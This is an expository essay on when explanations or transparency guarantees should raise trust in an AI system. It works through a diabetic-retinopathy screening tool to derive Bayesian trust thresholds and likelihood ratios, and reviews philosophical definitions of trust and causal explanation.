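# When an explanation or a transparency guarantee warrants trust in an AI system: the open problem of a formal account

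## The problem and its terms

Many of the AI systems that now advise on medical diagnoses, job applications and loans learn their rules from data, and these rules are too large and tangled for anyone to read. Mittelstadt points out in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a trained model can have millions of interdependent features. He calls a model a black box when observers cannot access its internals, or can access them but cannot understand them. People who must decide whether to act on such a system's output often hear that an explanation or more transparency will give them reason to trust it. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for producing these explanations. There is no accepted formal account of when this promise holds, that is, of which explanation or guarantee would change a particular person's beliefs enough, and would do so only where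 the system deserves trust.

Suppose an eye clinic is considering a screening tool that uses a photograph of the back of a patient's eye to estimate the probability that the patient has diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The vendor offers to show which parts of each photograph drove the result. The clinic has to work out how much that offer should change its opinion of the tool, if at all.

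### Explanation and transparency, trust and trustworthiness

The field's main terms have no settled meanings, as Mittelstadt acknowledges. He uses "transparency" for how people design, test and govern a system, and "interpretability" for how the model itself works. Philosophers of science who write about computation tend to use "transparency" for the degree to which people can know a system's algorithm, its code or its particular runs. This second sense is the one required for the question of trust.

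An explanation is an account, given to a person, of how or why a system produced an output or behaves as it does. Transparency and explanation do not always occur together. A vendor can publish all of its code without explaining anything to a clinic's nurses, or give the nurses a clear account while keeping the code secret. XAI researchers also use "explanation" for a simpler model that they fit to imitate the black box. Mittelstadt recommends treating these models as tools for deriving explanatory statements about the original.

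Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as an attitude that users have to grant, and they criticise the literature for often conflating the two. The trustor is the person or body that decides whether to trust, and the contract is the stated behaviour that the trustor trusts the system to maintain in a stated setting. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to keep the contract, whatever anyone believes about it. In their review of the psychology of trust in AI, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish both trust and trustworthiness from trusting behaviour. For example, a nurse whose manager orders her to use the screening tool relies on it when she acts on its output, but she may not trust it at all.

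Some philosophers think that nobody can fully trust a machine, because a machine cannot betray anyone. Duenser and Douglas suggest in reply that trust in technology has two objects, the device and the people who supply it. On either view, the clinic needs to know whether the tool will perform as its contract specifies, so the dispute matters less for the clinic than it may seem to.

### The claim that explanations build trust

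Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, treat "explainability fosters trust in AI" as a stock phrase that needs a philosophical defence. They try to supply one for medical systems by relating the justification of a system's trustworthiness to its user's need to monitor it. *Trust in Transparency* (2025) still calls explainability a critical part of building trust. When Duenser and Douglas sorted 172 papers by the ethical principle each connected with trust, 108 fell under "transparency and explainability". The next largest categories, "accountability" and "reliability and safety", had 23 each. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) complained that XAI researchers name trust as a main motive but seldom explain how their methods are supposed to lead to it.

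Explanations do seem to increase users' trust moderately. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and users' trust. In a more recent experiment on AI tools that review programmers' code, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), the mean trust score was 3.99 with full explanations attached to specific code changes and 3.41 with little or no explanation; the highest score anyone gave was 5. These results measure how much people say they trust a system, and a trust questionnaire cannot show whether the system merited the extra trust.

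### Kearns on trust in a context

Philosophers usually describe trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B to do X. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns 2022), an undergraduate honors thesis in philosophy at Stanford, adds a fourth, so that A trusts B to do X in context C. Kearns used to lend his car to a friend who had learned to drive in the suburbs. After the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco, Kearns still trusted him to drive alone around the neighbourhood, but not in the city. Kearns adds the context because A, B and X are the same in both cases.

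Each place is difference-making, meaning that if one swaps what stands in it and leaves the rest alone, the trust may lapse. "Context" could easily swell until it meant everything else that matters, and Kearns heads this off by admitting only four kinds of thing into C:

1. facts about A, including what A believes about herself (she has a doctorate in AI, or she holds some prejudice);
2. beliefs that A has about B;
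3. beliefs that A has about X, for instance that the task is close to impossible in the dark;
4. beliefs that A has about B's history of doing X in other contexts.

The last item makes the definition recursive, because each earlier context is also a set of this kind. The list excludes facts about B that A neither knows nor cares about. If the clinic's tool has a defect that nobody at the clinic has heard of, the defect is not part of C, however much harm it causes.

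Kearns starts from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, on which A is disposed to accept straight away that B will do X and to deflect questions about whether B will. Kearns thinks this account is too broad. He imagines a despot's aide who is certain that his ruler will invade a neighbouring country, never questions it, and dreads it. It would be strange to say that the aide trusts the ruler to invade. Kearns therefore adds the condition that A takes B's doing X as a means to one of A's own ends. There are other definitions of trust, and the clinic's choice among them will affect what it has to write down, but not the four-place form.

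Kearns is more cautious about XAI than much of the field. He argues that an explanation is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. If a mechanic truthfully explains that he hit the hood with a wrench and the car suddenly started, the explanation is good, but the customer should still find another mechanic. Soldiers, meanwhile, trust a platoon leader without hearing the reasons for an order. Because an explanation can change what someone believes, Kearns models it as an operation on the context C. Suppose that A does not trust B to do X in context C<sub>NT</sub>. An explanation leads A to form new beliefs, which results in a new context C<sub>T</sub>. If A trusts B to do X in C<sub>T</sub>, Kearns writes, the explanation technique was "difference-making to A's trust, and hence successful".

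Nobody can grade an explanation without saying whom it is for, because the facts in it affect trust only through the beliefs a particular trustor forms from them. A mathematics professor will form different beliefs from a description of an algorithm than someone who stopped studying mathematics at trigonometry. This seems right, but XAI researchers who speak of "the user" often overlook it.

### Three levels of transparency and one retinal image

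Kearns uses an analysis by Creel, a philosopher of science, to say what sort of beliefs an explanation might supply. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three things one can know about a program.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns an input into an output. Climate models can lack it because their programmers have patched them for years with local fixes that work for no principled reason, so the program may no longer follow the algorithm described on paper. Neural networks lack it too. An engineer may understand the procedure that trained a network, and in a small network may even trace every unit's response to a picture, but still not know what rule the network uses to sort pictures.

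Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realizes the algorithm, part by part. Creel's example comes from cosmology, where scientists ran the same model on two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their community had not known about. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular execution, including its hardware and input data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code will not reveal this. Reading the code will also not reveal the skew in the data behind a score that predicts reoffending from prior arrests in a country where the police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same crimes.

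Creel insists that one can have any of the three without the others. A person with a specific task may need only one.

Kearns matches these levels to his four kinds of contextual factor. Functional and structural transparency inform A's beliefs about B. Run transparency informs A's beliefs about B's track record and, because it covers the input data, about the task X. The match is useful but rather loose. Creel restricts her analysis to opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable people, and sets aside the case where users receive information they cannot understand. Kearns needs that case, because a disclosed fact changes a person's beliefs only if the person understands it. He recognizes that people will differ in what they understand, but gives no rule for predicting how.

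His worked example, on which the clinic above is based, shows how large the differences can be. Varun Gulshan and colleagues trained a neural network to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. Kearns describes it as a function from a grid of coloured pixels to a number between 0 and 1, with values above 0.5 counting as a positive result, and says ophthalmologists agreed with it more than 94% of the time. Nobody could say for certain whether its output depended on the lesions that ophthalmologists look at. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues then applied integrated gradients to the network, a method that compares a photograph with a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image, and scores each pixel for its contribution to the output. Clusters of high-scoring pixels appear as highlights on the photograph, some counting towards the diagnosis and some against it. For this network,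 the highlights tended to fall on lesions.

Kearns supposes that someone must decide whether to trust the network's prediction for a new photograph. This person can see earlier photographs with the network's predictions and the highlights on the new one, and knows that a panel of ophthalmologists agreed with the earlier predictions over 90% of the time. A layperson gets almost nothing from the highlights. Kearns says that he himself probably could not tell a lesion from a mote of dust on the lens. If he came to trust the network, it would be mostly because the panel had agreed with it. An ophthalmologist can check whether the highlighted pixels mark the kind of feature she would have used herself, and may trust or reject the prediction on that basis.

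Only one of the three pieces of information, the highlights, comes from XAI. By Kearns's test, the technique may therefore succeed with the ophthalmologist and fail with the layperson on the same photograph. So the clinic manager who buys the tool and the doctor who reads the flagged images are different trustors, and the vendor's highlights may be very useful to one and of little use to the other.

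### What counts as success

Now suppose the vendor cheats. The network has learned to respond to something irrelevant, such as the type of camera, and separate software finds the lesions in each photograph and colours them in. The ophthalmologist sees highlights exactly where she would have looked. She comes to believe that the tool uses lesions, loses her doubts and trusts it. In Kearns's terms, she has moved from C<sub>NT</sub> to C<sub>T</sub>, and the explanation was successful.

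The account allows this verdict because C contains beliefs about the tool, true or false, and leaves out facts the ophthalmologist does not know. Kearns also makes the trustor the final judge of whether she trusts, so that her state "cannot be somehow incorrect". He accepts that if A says the colour of B's shirt matters to her trust, then shirt colour belongs in C. This is defensible as a description of trust, because people do trust for bad reasons and a theory of trust has to cover those cases. It becomes a problem when Kearns turns the description into a goal, restating the aim of XAI as finding contexts where trust is absent and adding explanation until it is present. Under that aim, the vendor's forgery succeeds, and honest highlights that showed the ophthalmologist the camera artefact, and so kept her from trusting a bad tool, would count as a failure.

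Kearns does not want this. He hopes in passing that the new context will be one "where trust is more appropriate", and in his story of the mechanic, an explanation rightly destroys trust. But he never turns that hope into a condition. There is also evidence for the worry. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), many explanations have increased users' feelings of trust whether or not they were true and faithful to the model. Duenser and Douglas warn that someone who offers explanations to foster trust could steer users towards a preferred belief. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* calls the missing condition warranted trust, which is roughly trust caused by the system's trustworthiness.

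Kearns deliberately leaves open whether trust is even the right criterion, or whether one might instead want a mathematical proof about a model's decision boundaries or a guarantee that it is robust against specific failures. He calls these promising future work. They are closely related to what one can call a transparency guarantee, a promise, with stated conditions and error rates, that what someone discloses about a system is true or is sufficient for a stated purpose. If we fit such a guarantee into his account as it stands, a proof and a slogan that convince the trustor equally well have the same standing. She will form a belief about B when she hears of a proof, but C does not include how often a given kind of assurance turns out to be wrong.

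The account also provides no way to measure how much trust an explanation warrants. Kearns compares his contexts to the belief sets on which a Bayesian conditions, but he says that one need not think of trust as anything like a conditional probability, because he wants to cover trust that nobody calculated. The clinic therefore can't use the account to judge whether an explanation changed its ophthalmologist's trust enough.

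### The problem as a schema

Nobody has given this problem a canonical statement. Different authors have formalized different parts of it. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, treat transparency as a relation: a system is transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that its structure can answer the questions that the role entitles that person to ask. They argue that the field has lacked a general formal account connecting such questions to the information a system's structure can support, and they supply one, while deliberately leaving out whether the person can understand the answer. Kearns deals with the person's beliefs and leaves out whether they are true. A statement that covered both sides would have to look something like this, with every blank filled in:

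> Trustor ___ will rely on a system to keep contract ___ if the probability that it keeps the contract is above ___. The trustor initially puts that probability at ___, then receives evidence ___, which may be an explanation or a guarantee. Such evidence has probability ___ of not appearing if the system keeps the contract, and probability ___ of appearing if the system breaks it. These statements assume ___.

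The clinic's version, next to what Kearns provides for each blank, would run as follows.

| Blank | For the clinic | In Kearns's account |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor | The ophthalmologist who reads flagged photographs | A |
| Contract | Flag a stated share of diseased eyes, in photographs from the clinic's own camera | X, with part of the setting in C |
| Prior belief | Her probability, before the vendor shows her anything, that the tool does this | Beliefs in C<sub>NT</sub>, without numbers |
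| Threshold | The probability above which using the tool beats reading every photograph herself | None |
| Evidence | Highlighted pixels, an audit, a proof | Explanations and disclosures; proofs left for later |
| Error rates | How often such evidence would favour a bad tool, or fail to favour a good one | None |
| Assumptions | For example, that the highlights come from the same computation as the result | None |

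A vendor who fills in only the evidence line has not yet given the clinic a reason to change its mind. If a tool that misses half the diseased eyes would produce equally convincing highlights, seeing them should not change the ophthalmologist's probability, even if they make her feel better about the tool.

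## State what the system is trusted to do and how sure the trustor must be

The clinic can fill in two of the schema's blanks, the contract and the threshold, before the vendor shows it any evidence. It should start with the contract, because a probability of 0.9 is meaningless without a specified event.

### Commitments and contracts

Contractual trust comes from philosophers who were writing about people. On Katherine Hawley's definition, we trust someone with a task when we think she is committed to it and rely on her to follow through. We distrust her when we recognise the commitment but do not rely on her. These commitments can be implicit or explicit, trivial or weighty, and a person can acquire one just by taking a job. Without a commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Hawley imagines two armed strangers who meet in a lawless desert. Neither has promised to spare the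 other, so if one of them shoots, he shows many vices but is not being untrustworthy. Similarly, we rely on a shelf to hold our books, but we do not trust it in this sense or blame it if it falls.

In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), Tallant uses "contractual trust" for the relation between two agents and an action, and repairs Hawley's definition. He describes a shopper who knows that an online retailer keeps its promise to deliver before Christmas, but who buys from a local store to support it. Hawley's definition wrongly implies that she distrusts the retailer. Tallant therefore adds that distrust requires doubts about whether the other party would meet its commitment, and that someone can trust without relying if she believes that she could rely. The repair matters to anyone who counts sales of a tool to find out whether explanations build trust, because a clinic that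 turns down the screening tool over its price may still trust it completely.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea to machines and contends that all trust between people and AI is contractual. A person trusts a system with a contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does. This definition does not require the system itself to have made a commitment. The screening tool has promised nothing, so by Hawley's standard the clinic can rely on it, as on the shelf, but cannot trust it. The paper answers that people attribute intentions to AI, so "reliance" is the wrong word for their attitude. That seems weak for a program that returns a number between 0 and 1. The paper's better reason for speaking of contracts is that the word implies an obligation on the developer. The clinic can then be unsure whether the vendor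 has committed itself to a certain performance and, separately, whether the tool can deliver it. A signed warranty settles the vendor's commitment but is only indirect evidence of what the tool can do.

The contract must be explicit because users may otherwise assume one that the developer never intended the system to keep. The contract also determines which evidence is relevant. For example, the number of neurons responsible for a prediction may bear on a system's energy use, but probably not on whether disabled people can use it. A system that fails the most obvious contract may still be worth trusting under another. A medical classifier that is too inaccurate for diagnosis may still be worth trusting as a source of leads for research, if it reveals strong correlations in the data.

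*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* also treats context as part of the contract, whereas Kearns treats it as a separate element. A model can do well on cases that resemble its training data and badly on cases with features that were rare in that data, even though the task looks the same.

A usable contract for the clinic might require the tool to flag at least 95 of every 100 eyes that have diabetic retinopathy, and at most 10 of every 100 that do not, in photographs that the clinic's staff take of its own patients with its own camera. All the clinic's figures here are invented. Without the limit on flagging eyes that don't have the disease, a tool that flagged every photograph would satisfy the contract. The vendor could point to results from a hospital with better equipment if the contract didn't specify the clinic's camera.

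### Why trust needs risk

In the same paper, trust exists only where the trustor perceives a risk. She must believe that a bad outcome for her from relying on the system is possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or an undeservedly high interest rate. Kearns traces such dangers to a lack of certainty. He would not say he was in danger if he were certain that a cyclist would stop for him.

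This condition rules out much research. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* applies it to ERASER, a collection of seven datasets for studying explanations of language models. The paper sorts the tasks by how much reading they demand and how serious a mistake would be. Only two or three demand enough effort and carry enough risk to make trust a meaningful question. One of these is judging whether a treatment had an effect from the report of a clinical trial. Asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness. By the same reasoning, an ophthalmologist who admires the screening tool at a trade fair does not yet trust it, because no patient is at risk.

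### What trust in a model's correctness amounts to

XAI researchers often speak of trusting a model to be correct. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* concludes that this means having access to the patterns that distinguish the model's correct cases from its incorrect ones, not trusting it to have high accuracy. The paper supports this with a thought experiment about a trained model that is right half the time on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. Suppose that its errors are not random, and that an explanation reveals a bias that makes it more likely to be right on some kinds of case than on others. A user who knows this can anticipate when the model will be right, although its overall accuracy has not changed.

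Suppose half of a clinic's photographs are sharp and half are blurred. A tool classifies 95% of the sharp ones and 5% of the blurred ones correctly, so its overall accuracy is 50%. An ophthalmologist who knows only the overall figure should ignore the tool, but one who knows its accuracy on each type can accept its result for every sharp photograph.

On one reading, the explanation has helped her find a different contract. The tool does not meet the contract "right about 95% of photographs", but it does meet "right about 95% of sharp photographs". Ferrario and Loi object to the original example on the grounds that a user's ability to judge when a model is correct does not make the model more accurate. They argue that at best it improves the person's use of the model, and then it is unclear whether the user is trusting the AI or the public is trusting the AI as a particular person uses it.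 The narrower contract partly answers this objection because it is still about the tool. But someone at the clinic now has to separate the sharp photographs from the blurred ones, so a patient who relies on the result is also trusting that person.

The example also supports explanation less than it appears to. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* notes that calibrated probabilities, which are confidence scores that match how often the model is right, can produce the same effect. A user can act on these scores without learning anything about the model's reasons.

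### Three definitions of trust, and what an explanation would have to change

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers work from 2012 to June 2022 and finds no single definition of appropriate trust. It sorts the competing concepts by whether they concern a person's beliefs, intentions or actions. What an explanation must achieve depends on which definition is used.

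If trust is the belief that a system will keep a contract, a successful explanation raises the probability the trustor assigns to the system keeping it. The clinic can compare that probability with a threshold and, later, with how often such tools work. The drawback of this definition is that people can have the belief without the trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes how another driver swerved across a narrow highway and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he would have given the same estimate of the average driver's goodwill as before, and he relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer stop being suspicious of them. Experiments have had mixed results on how much people's beliefs about a system affect what they do. In a 1994 study that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its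 reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study of a device for identifying targets in combat, however, participants who knew how reliable the device was relied on it more than those who did not.

Kearns started from Nguyen's account, on which trusting something means not questioning whether it will do its job. Someone who tests the ground before each step across a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but doesn't trust it. An experienced climber trusts her rope because she doesn't think about whether it will hold, and she can give her full attention to the climb. Nguyen thinks that beings with limited attention have to treat some questions as settled, and an ophthalmologist with hundreds of photographs to review has limited attention.

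On this definition, an explanation succeeds when people stop asking questions. This describes how people work with familiar instruments better than any probability does, and it explains why people can have good reasons to trust something before they actually trust it. Novice climbers often know that modern ropes do not break in normal use but still cannot stop worrying. Nguyen reports that they overcome this by practising falling repeatedly.

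But practice falls are not an explanation, and the novice had good reason to think the rope sound before she took them. If the aim is to stop people asking questions, repetition may work better than evidence. This kind of trust also resists considerations that would normally count against the belief, so an ophthalmologist who has it is less likely to heed an honest warning about the tool. Nguyen allows a person to ask general questions about something she trusts, but not to question particular results. A memory researcher can study how fallible memory is and still trust her own, as long as she doesn't question particular memories. This is a problem for XAI, because an ophthalmologist who inspects the highlights on each photograph before accepting the result is questioning particular outputs. One thorough audit before the clinic adopts the tool fits Nguyen's account better than a separate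 explanation for every patient. He does not claim that his account covers all trust, and he is more confident that the attitude exists than he is of the details.

The remaining definition identifies trust with reliance under little or no supervision. Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, develops it for "e-trust" among the artificial agents of a distributed system. As Kearns summarises the model, an agent assesses another by the share of its past actions that succeeded, then delegates a task to it and supervises it only to a limited degree. The less it trusts, the more it supervises. Ferrario and Loi apply the idea to doctors and distinguish four types by combining belief with monitoring:

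- a trained physician who has learned the tool's error patterns, believes with good reason that it is trustworthy, and hardly checks it;
- a careful physician who thinks the tool does what it promises, but only under supervision, and so checks it closely;
- a naïve enthusiast who hardly checks it because colleagues praised it or the interface is pleasant;
- a sceptic who started the job a few days ago, has no view of the tool yet, and checks everything.

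This definition has the advantage that a clinic can observe monitoring, for example by counting second readings or the minutes that staff spend on them. But monitoring can fall for reasons unrelated to trust. Ferrario and Loi mention a physician who has read about a system's good test results and still wants to supervise it but is not free to. They also see a more basic conflict between explanation and this sort of trust. Clinicians mainly use explanations to decide whether a suspicious output is an error, which is itself a form of monitoring. So doctors who used an explanation tool diligently would monitor the system more and, by this definition, trust it less. Ferrario and Loi accept this consequence and doubt that explainability contributes to a physician's trust in the AI itself.

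The clinic's decision has to start from what it believes about the tool, because a lack of questions or checks can't show whether relying on the tool is a good idea. The clinic also has to weigh the burden of monitoring it.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the trustor's probability that the system meets the contract, which is different from the system's accuracy. If the contract requires a tool to flag 95% of diseased eyes, p is 1 if the ophthalmologist is certain that it does and 0.5 if they think there is an even chance.

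Measure everything against the alternative of not relying on the system, and give that alternative the value 0. For the clinic, it means that the ophthalmologist reads every photograph herself. If she relies on the tool and it keeps the contract, she gains G. If it breaks the contract, she loses L. The expected value of relying is then

p × G − (1 − p) × L,

and relying is the better choice when this is greater than 0. Rearranging gives

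p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. It depends only on the ratio of L to G, so the clinic can measure both in any common unit. The formula also clarifies the condition about risk. If L is 0, the threshold is 0, and the trustor should rely on the system whatever anyone tells her about it. If p is 1, she needs no further evidence.

Suppose that a tool that keeps the contract would save the ophthalmologist time worth 1 unit, and one that breaks it would do 9 units of harm through missed disease. The threshold for relying on the tool is then 9 / (1 + 9), or 0.9. If she puts the probability that the tool keeps the contract at 0.8 before the vendor shows her anything, the expected value of relying on it is 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or −1, so she should still read the photographs herself even though she thinks the tool is probably good.

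To change this, the vendor's evidence must raise the probability that the tool keeps the contract from 0.8 to above the threshold of 0.9. In odds, that is from 4:1 to above 9:1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the tool keeps the contract than if it does not. The ophthalmologist should therefore rely on the tool if the likelihood ratio is above 9/4, or 2.25, and is indifferent if it is exactly 2.25.

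Suppose 90% of good tools would produce highlights as convincing as the ones the vendor shows her. For the ratio to reach 2.25, at most 40% of bad tools can do the same. If 60% of bad tools would, the ratio is only 1.5, and her probability rises from 0.8 to about 0.86. That gives her reason to trust the tool more, but not enough to use it. A study that recorded only the rise in her trust would still count the highlights as a success.

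In general, the likelihood ratio must exceed (L / G) × (1 − p) / p, where p is now the prior. With G fixed at 1, this threshold changes with the stakes and the prior as follows.

| Loss L | Threshold | Ratio needed from a prior of 0.5 | From 0.8 | From 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.47 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99 | 24.75 | 5.21 |

Where the figure is below 1, the trustor is above the threshold and should rely on the tool before she sees any evidence. An explanation can then change what she should do only if it counts strongly enough against the tool. With a prior of 0.95 and a loss of 9, for example, evidence with a ratio below 0.47 should make her stop relying on it.

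This calculation treats the contract as either kept or broken, but a tool that flags 94 diseased eyes in 100 does far less harm than one that flags 50, so L has to be an average over the ways the tool might fail. The clinic will also find it hard to weigh a patient's sight against an hour of a doctor's time, and equally hard to defend a prior of 0.8 rather than 0.7, but it faces these judgments whether or not it writes them down. A prior of 0.7 would raise the required ratio from 2.25 to about 3.9.

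### When the trustor can check

So far the ophthalmologist could either rely on the tool without checks or read everything herself. In practice she could also use the tool and check some of its results. Suppose checking subtracts 0.1 units from the expected value but reduces the loss from a bad tool from 9 to 3. The expected value of supervised use is then p − 3(1 − p) − 0.1, which is positive when p is above 0.775. Her prior is 0.8, so she can start using the tool under supervision without any evidence from the vendor.

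The checks are worth doing until the harm they can be expected to prevent, 6(1 − p), falls below 0.1, which happens when p passes about 0.983. To get there from 0.8, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 14.75, much stronger than the 2.25 that would have justified using the tool if checking had been impossible. Anyone who defines trust as low monitoring should therefore hold explanations to the higher standard.

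With these losses, if checking adds a further loss of 0.6 units or more, supervised use is never better than both alternatives, and the threshold of 0.9 applies again. If the checks consist of looking at highlights, the time that takes is part of the added loss.

### Vague contracts and borrowed thresholds

Suppose the vendor claims only that the tool "detects diabetic retinopathy" and supports this with an audit on photographs from a large hospital. The audit result might be five times as probable for a tool that works at the hospital as for one that does not. If the clinic uses that ratio, its probability that the tool works rises from 0.8 to about 0.95, and it adopts the tool. But the clinic needs a tool that works with its own camera. If many tools pass at the hospital and fail with cheaper cameras, the audit result might be only 1.2 times as probable for a tool that works at the clinic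 as for one that does not. The probability then rises only to about 0.83, and the clinic should not rely on the tool. Even if the vendor reports the audit honestly, a clinic that uses the first ratio mistakes strong evidence that the tool meets a contract for the hospital's photographs for strong evidence that it meets a contract for the clinic's own.

Trusting a system to be "fair" is too imprecise. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* points out that no solution satisfies all the formal measures of fairness, so if a contract says only that a tool is fair, the vendor can choose whichever measure the tool passes. A single overall rating of trust is also imprecise, because it misrepresents expectations that differ by task when it averages them. The paper quotes the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is confident that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally confident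 that it will crash on long ones.

Even with a precise contract, different trustors can have different thresholds. A patient who relies on the tool might accept an all-clear and go home, saving an afternoon but risking her sight. For her, L might be 49 times G, which makes the threshold 0.98. Starting from 0.8, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12.25, so evidence just strong enough for the ophthalmologist leaves her well short. A regulator might be deciding whether to allow the tool in districts that have no ophthalmologist. The alternative there is no screening, so a good tool gains much more and a bad one may do less additional harm. If G and L are both 3, the threshold is 0.5. A regulator that used the clinic's threshold of 0.9 would reject a tool with a 0.8 probability of being good, although its expected value in those districts is 1.8 units.

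*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* notes that an expert who examines an AI for others does not necessarily come to trust it, because she may not be vulnerable to its decisions. A patient can treat a regulator's approval as evidence and update her probability, but she must still compare the result with her own threshold.

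## Say what the explanation makes a difference to

When the vendor and the ophthalmologist say that the tool's highlights make a difference, they may mean different things. The vendor may mean that the highlighted pixels affected the tool's result. The ophthalmologist needs to know whether seeing the highlights should change her belief that the tool meets its contract. If an accurate highlight fell on a mark left by the camera, it would show her what affected the result and give her a reason to trust the tool less.

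### Differences to the output

The philosopher James Woodward's widely used definition of a direct cause provides a way to test the vendor's claim. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X (a change made from outside the system) would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable in the set stays fixed. To find out whether lesions caused a positive result, an engineer could paint them out of the photograph, leave the other pixels alone and run the tool again. If the score falls from 0.93 to 0.2, the lesions were a cause.

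What counts as a cause depends on the choice of variables. If every pixel is a separate variable, perhaps no change to a single pixel would alter the result, and then no pixel counts as a cause. But a variable that covers all the pixels of a lesion may count as one. A result can also have several causes. Painting out either a small lesion or a large camera mark might be enough to reverse it. Many XAI methods report only the smallest change that would reverse a result, so they would report the lesion and omit the mark.

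Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, measure the degree to which a feature is sufficient or necessary for a result. They define the probability of sufficiency as the probability of the result given the feature, and the probability of necessity as the probability of the feature given the result. They defend the second definition with an example of 100 imaginary loan applications.

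| | Degree | No degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Denied | 45 | 40 | 85 |

Only 5 of the 15 successful applicants have a degree, so a degree's probability of necessity for approval is 1/3. A rival measure is the share of applicants without a degree whom the lender turned down, which is 40 out of 50, or 4/5. That figure makes a degree look almost indispensable, but it is high mostly because the lender rarely approves anyone. The lender also turned down 45 of the 50 applicants with a degree. Watson and colleagues therefore seem to have chosen the better measure.

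Counts like these do not establish causes, so Watson and colleagues also give causal versions. Causal sufficiency is the probability that introducing the feature would produce the result in cases that lack both. Causal necessity is the probability that removing the feature would remove the result in cases that have both. An engineer could approximate these for the clinic by adding lesions to photographs that the tool passed and painting them out of photographs that it flagged.

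Several popular methods use the probability of sufficiency. The "anchors" method, for example, looks for a simple rule under which the model nearly always gives the same result, and the precision of that rule is its probability of sufficiency. Watson and colleagues' algorithm finds every minimal set of factors whose sufficiency exceeds a chosen level, if it has the exact probabilities. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) unifies the two standards and applies the result to CT scans that may show bleeding, among other things.

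Watson and colleagues' framework accounts for which factors people choose to consider and how they rank them by preference, but not for what people believe. The ophthalmologist could therefore learn nothing new from an explanation that scores perfectly for necessity and sufficiency.

### Explanations relative to what someone knows

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built the listener's beliefs into the definition of explanation. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, set out his version formally. When a person knows a fact E but did not expect it, X explains E to her if she did not already know X and if X raises the probability of E in her beliefs once E is removed and the rest are left as intact as possible. In Gärdenfors's example, Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A friend who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear how often asbestos workers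 get the disease. Someone who knows that asbestos is dangerous but does not know Mr Johansson needs to hear that he worked with it.

But raising the probability of something is not the same as causing it. A symptom makes a disease more probable, and might well be the reason the doctor believes the patient has it, but it isn't the reason the patient has it. Chajewska and Halpern conclude that explaining a fact and explaining a belief require different answers.

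Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the dependence on knowledge and add causation. They represent what an agent knows by the set of situations she considers possible. X explains a fact to her if four conditions hold:

1. The fact is true in every situation she considers possible.
2. In each of those situations where X is true, X is a sufficient cause of the fact.
3. No part of X would satisfy condition 2 by itself.
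4. She considers it possible that X is true and possible that it is false.

Their example, borrowed from Gärdenfors, is Victoria's suntan. She could have got it at a tanning salon, or by going to the Canary Islands when it was sunny there. Someone who knows only that she is tanned has five possibilities to consider: the salon alone, the holiday with sun, the holiday without sun plus the salon, sun in the islands plus the salon but no holiday, and all three. "She went to the Canaries" fails condition 2 because, in the third possibility, she went but saw no sun and got her tan at the salon. "She went to the Canaries and it was sunny" meets the condition. If the listener already knows that it was sunny, the third possibility is ruled out and the holiday alone is a full explanation. If he is only 90% sure that it was sunny, given that she went and is tanned, Halpern and Pearl call the holiday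 a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

The definition applies to AI without much trouble. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) applies it to a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. The agent in the example already knows that the animal has eight eyes and no stinger, so a good explanation has to provide other information.

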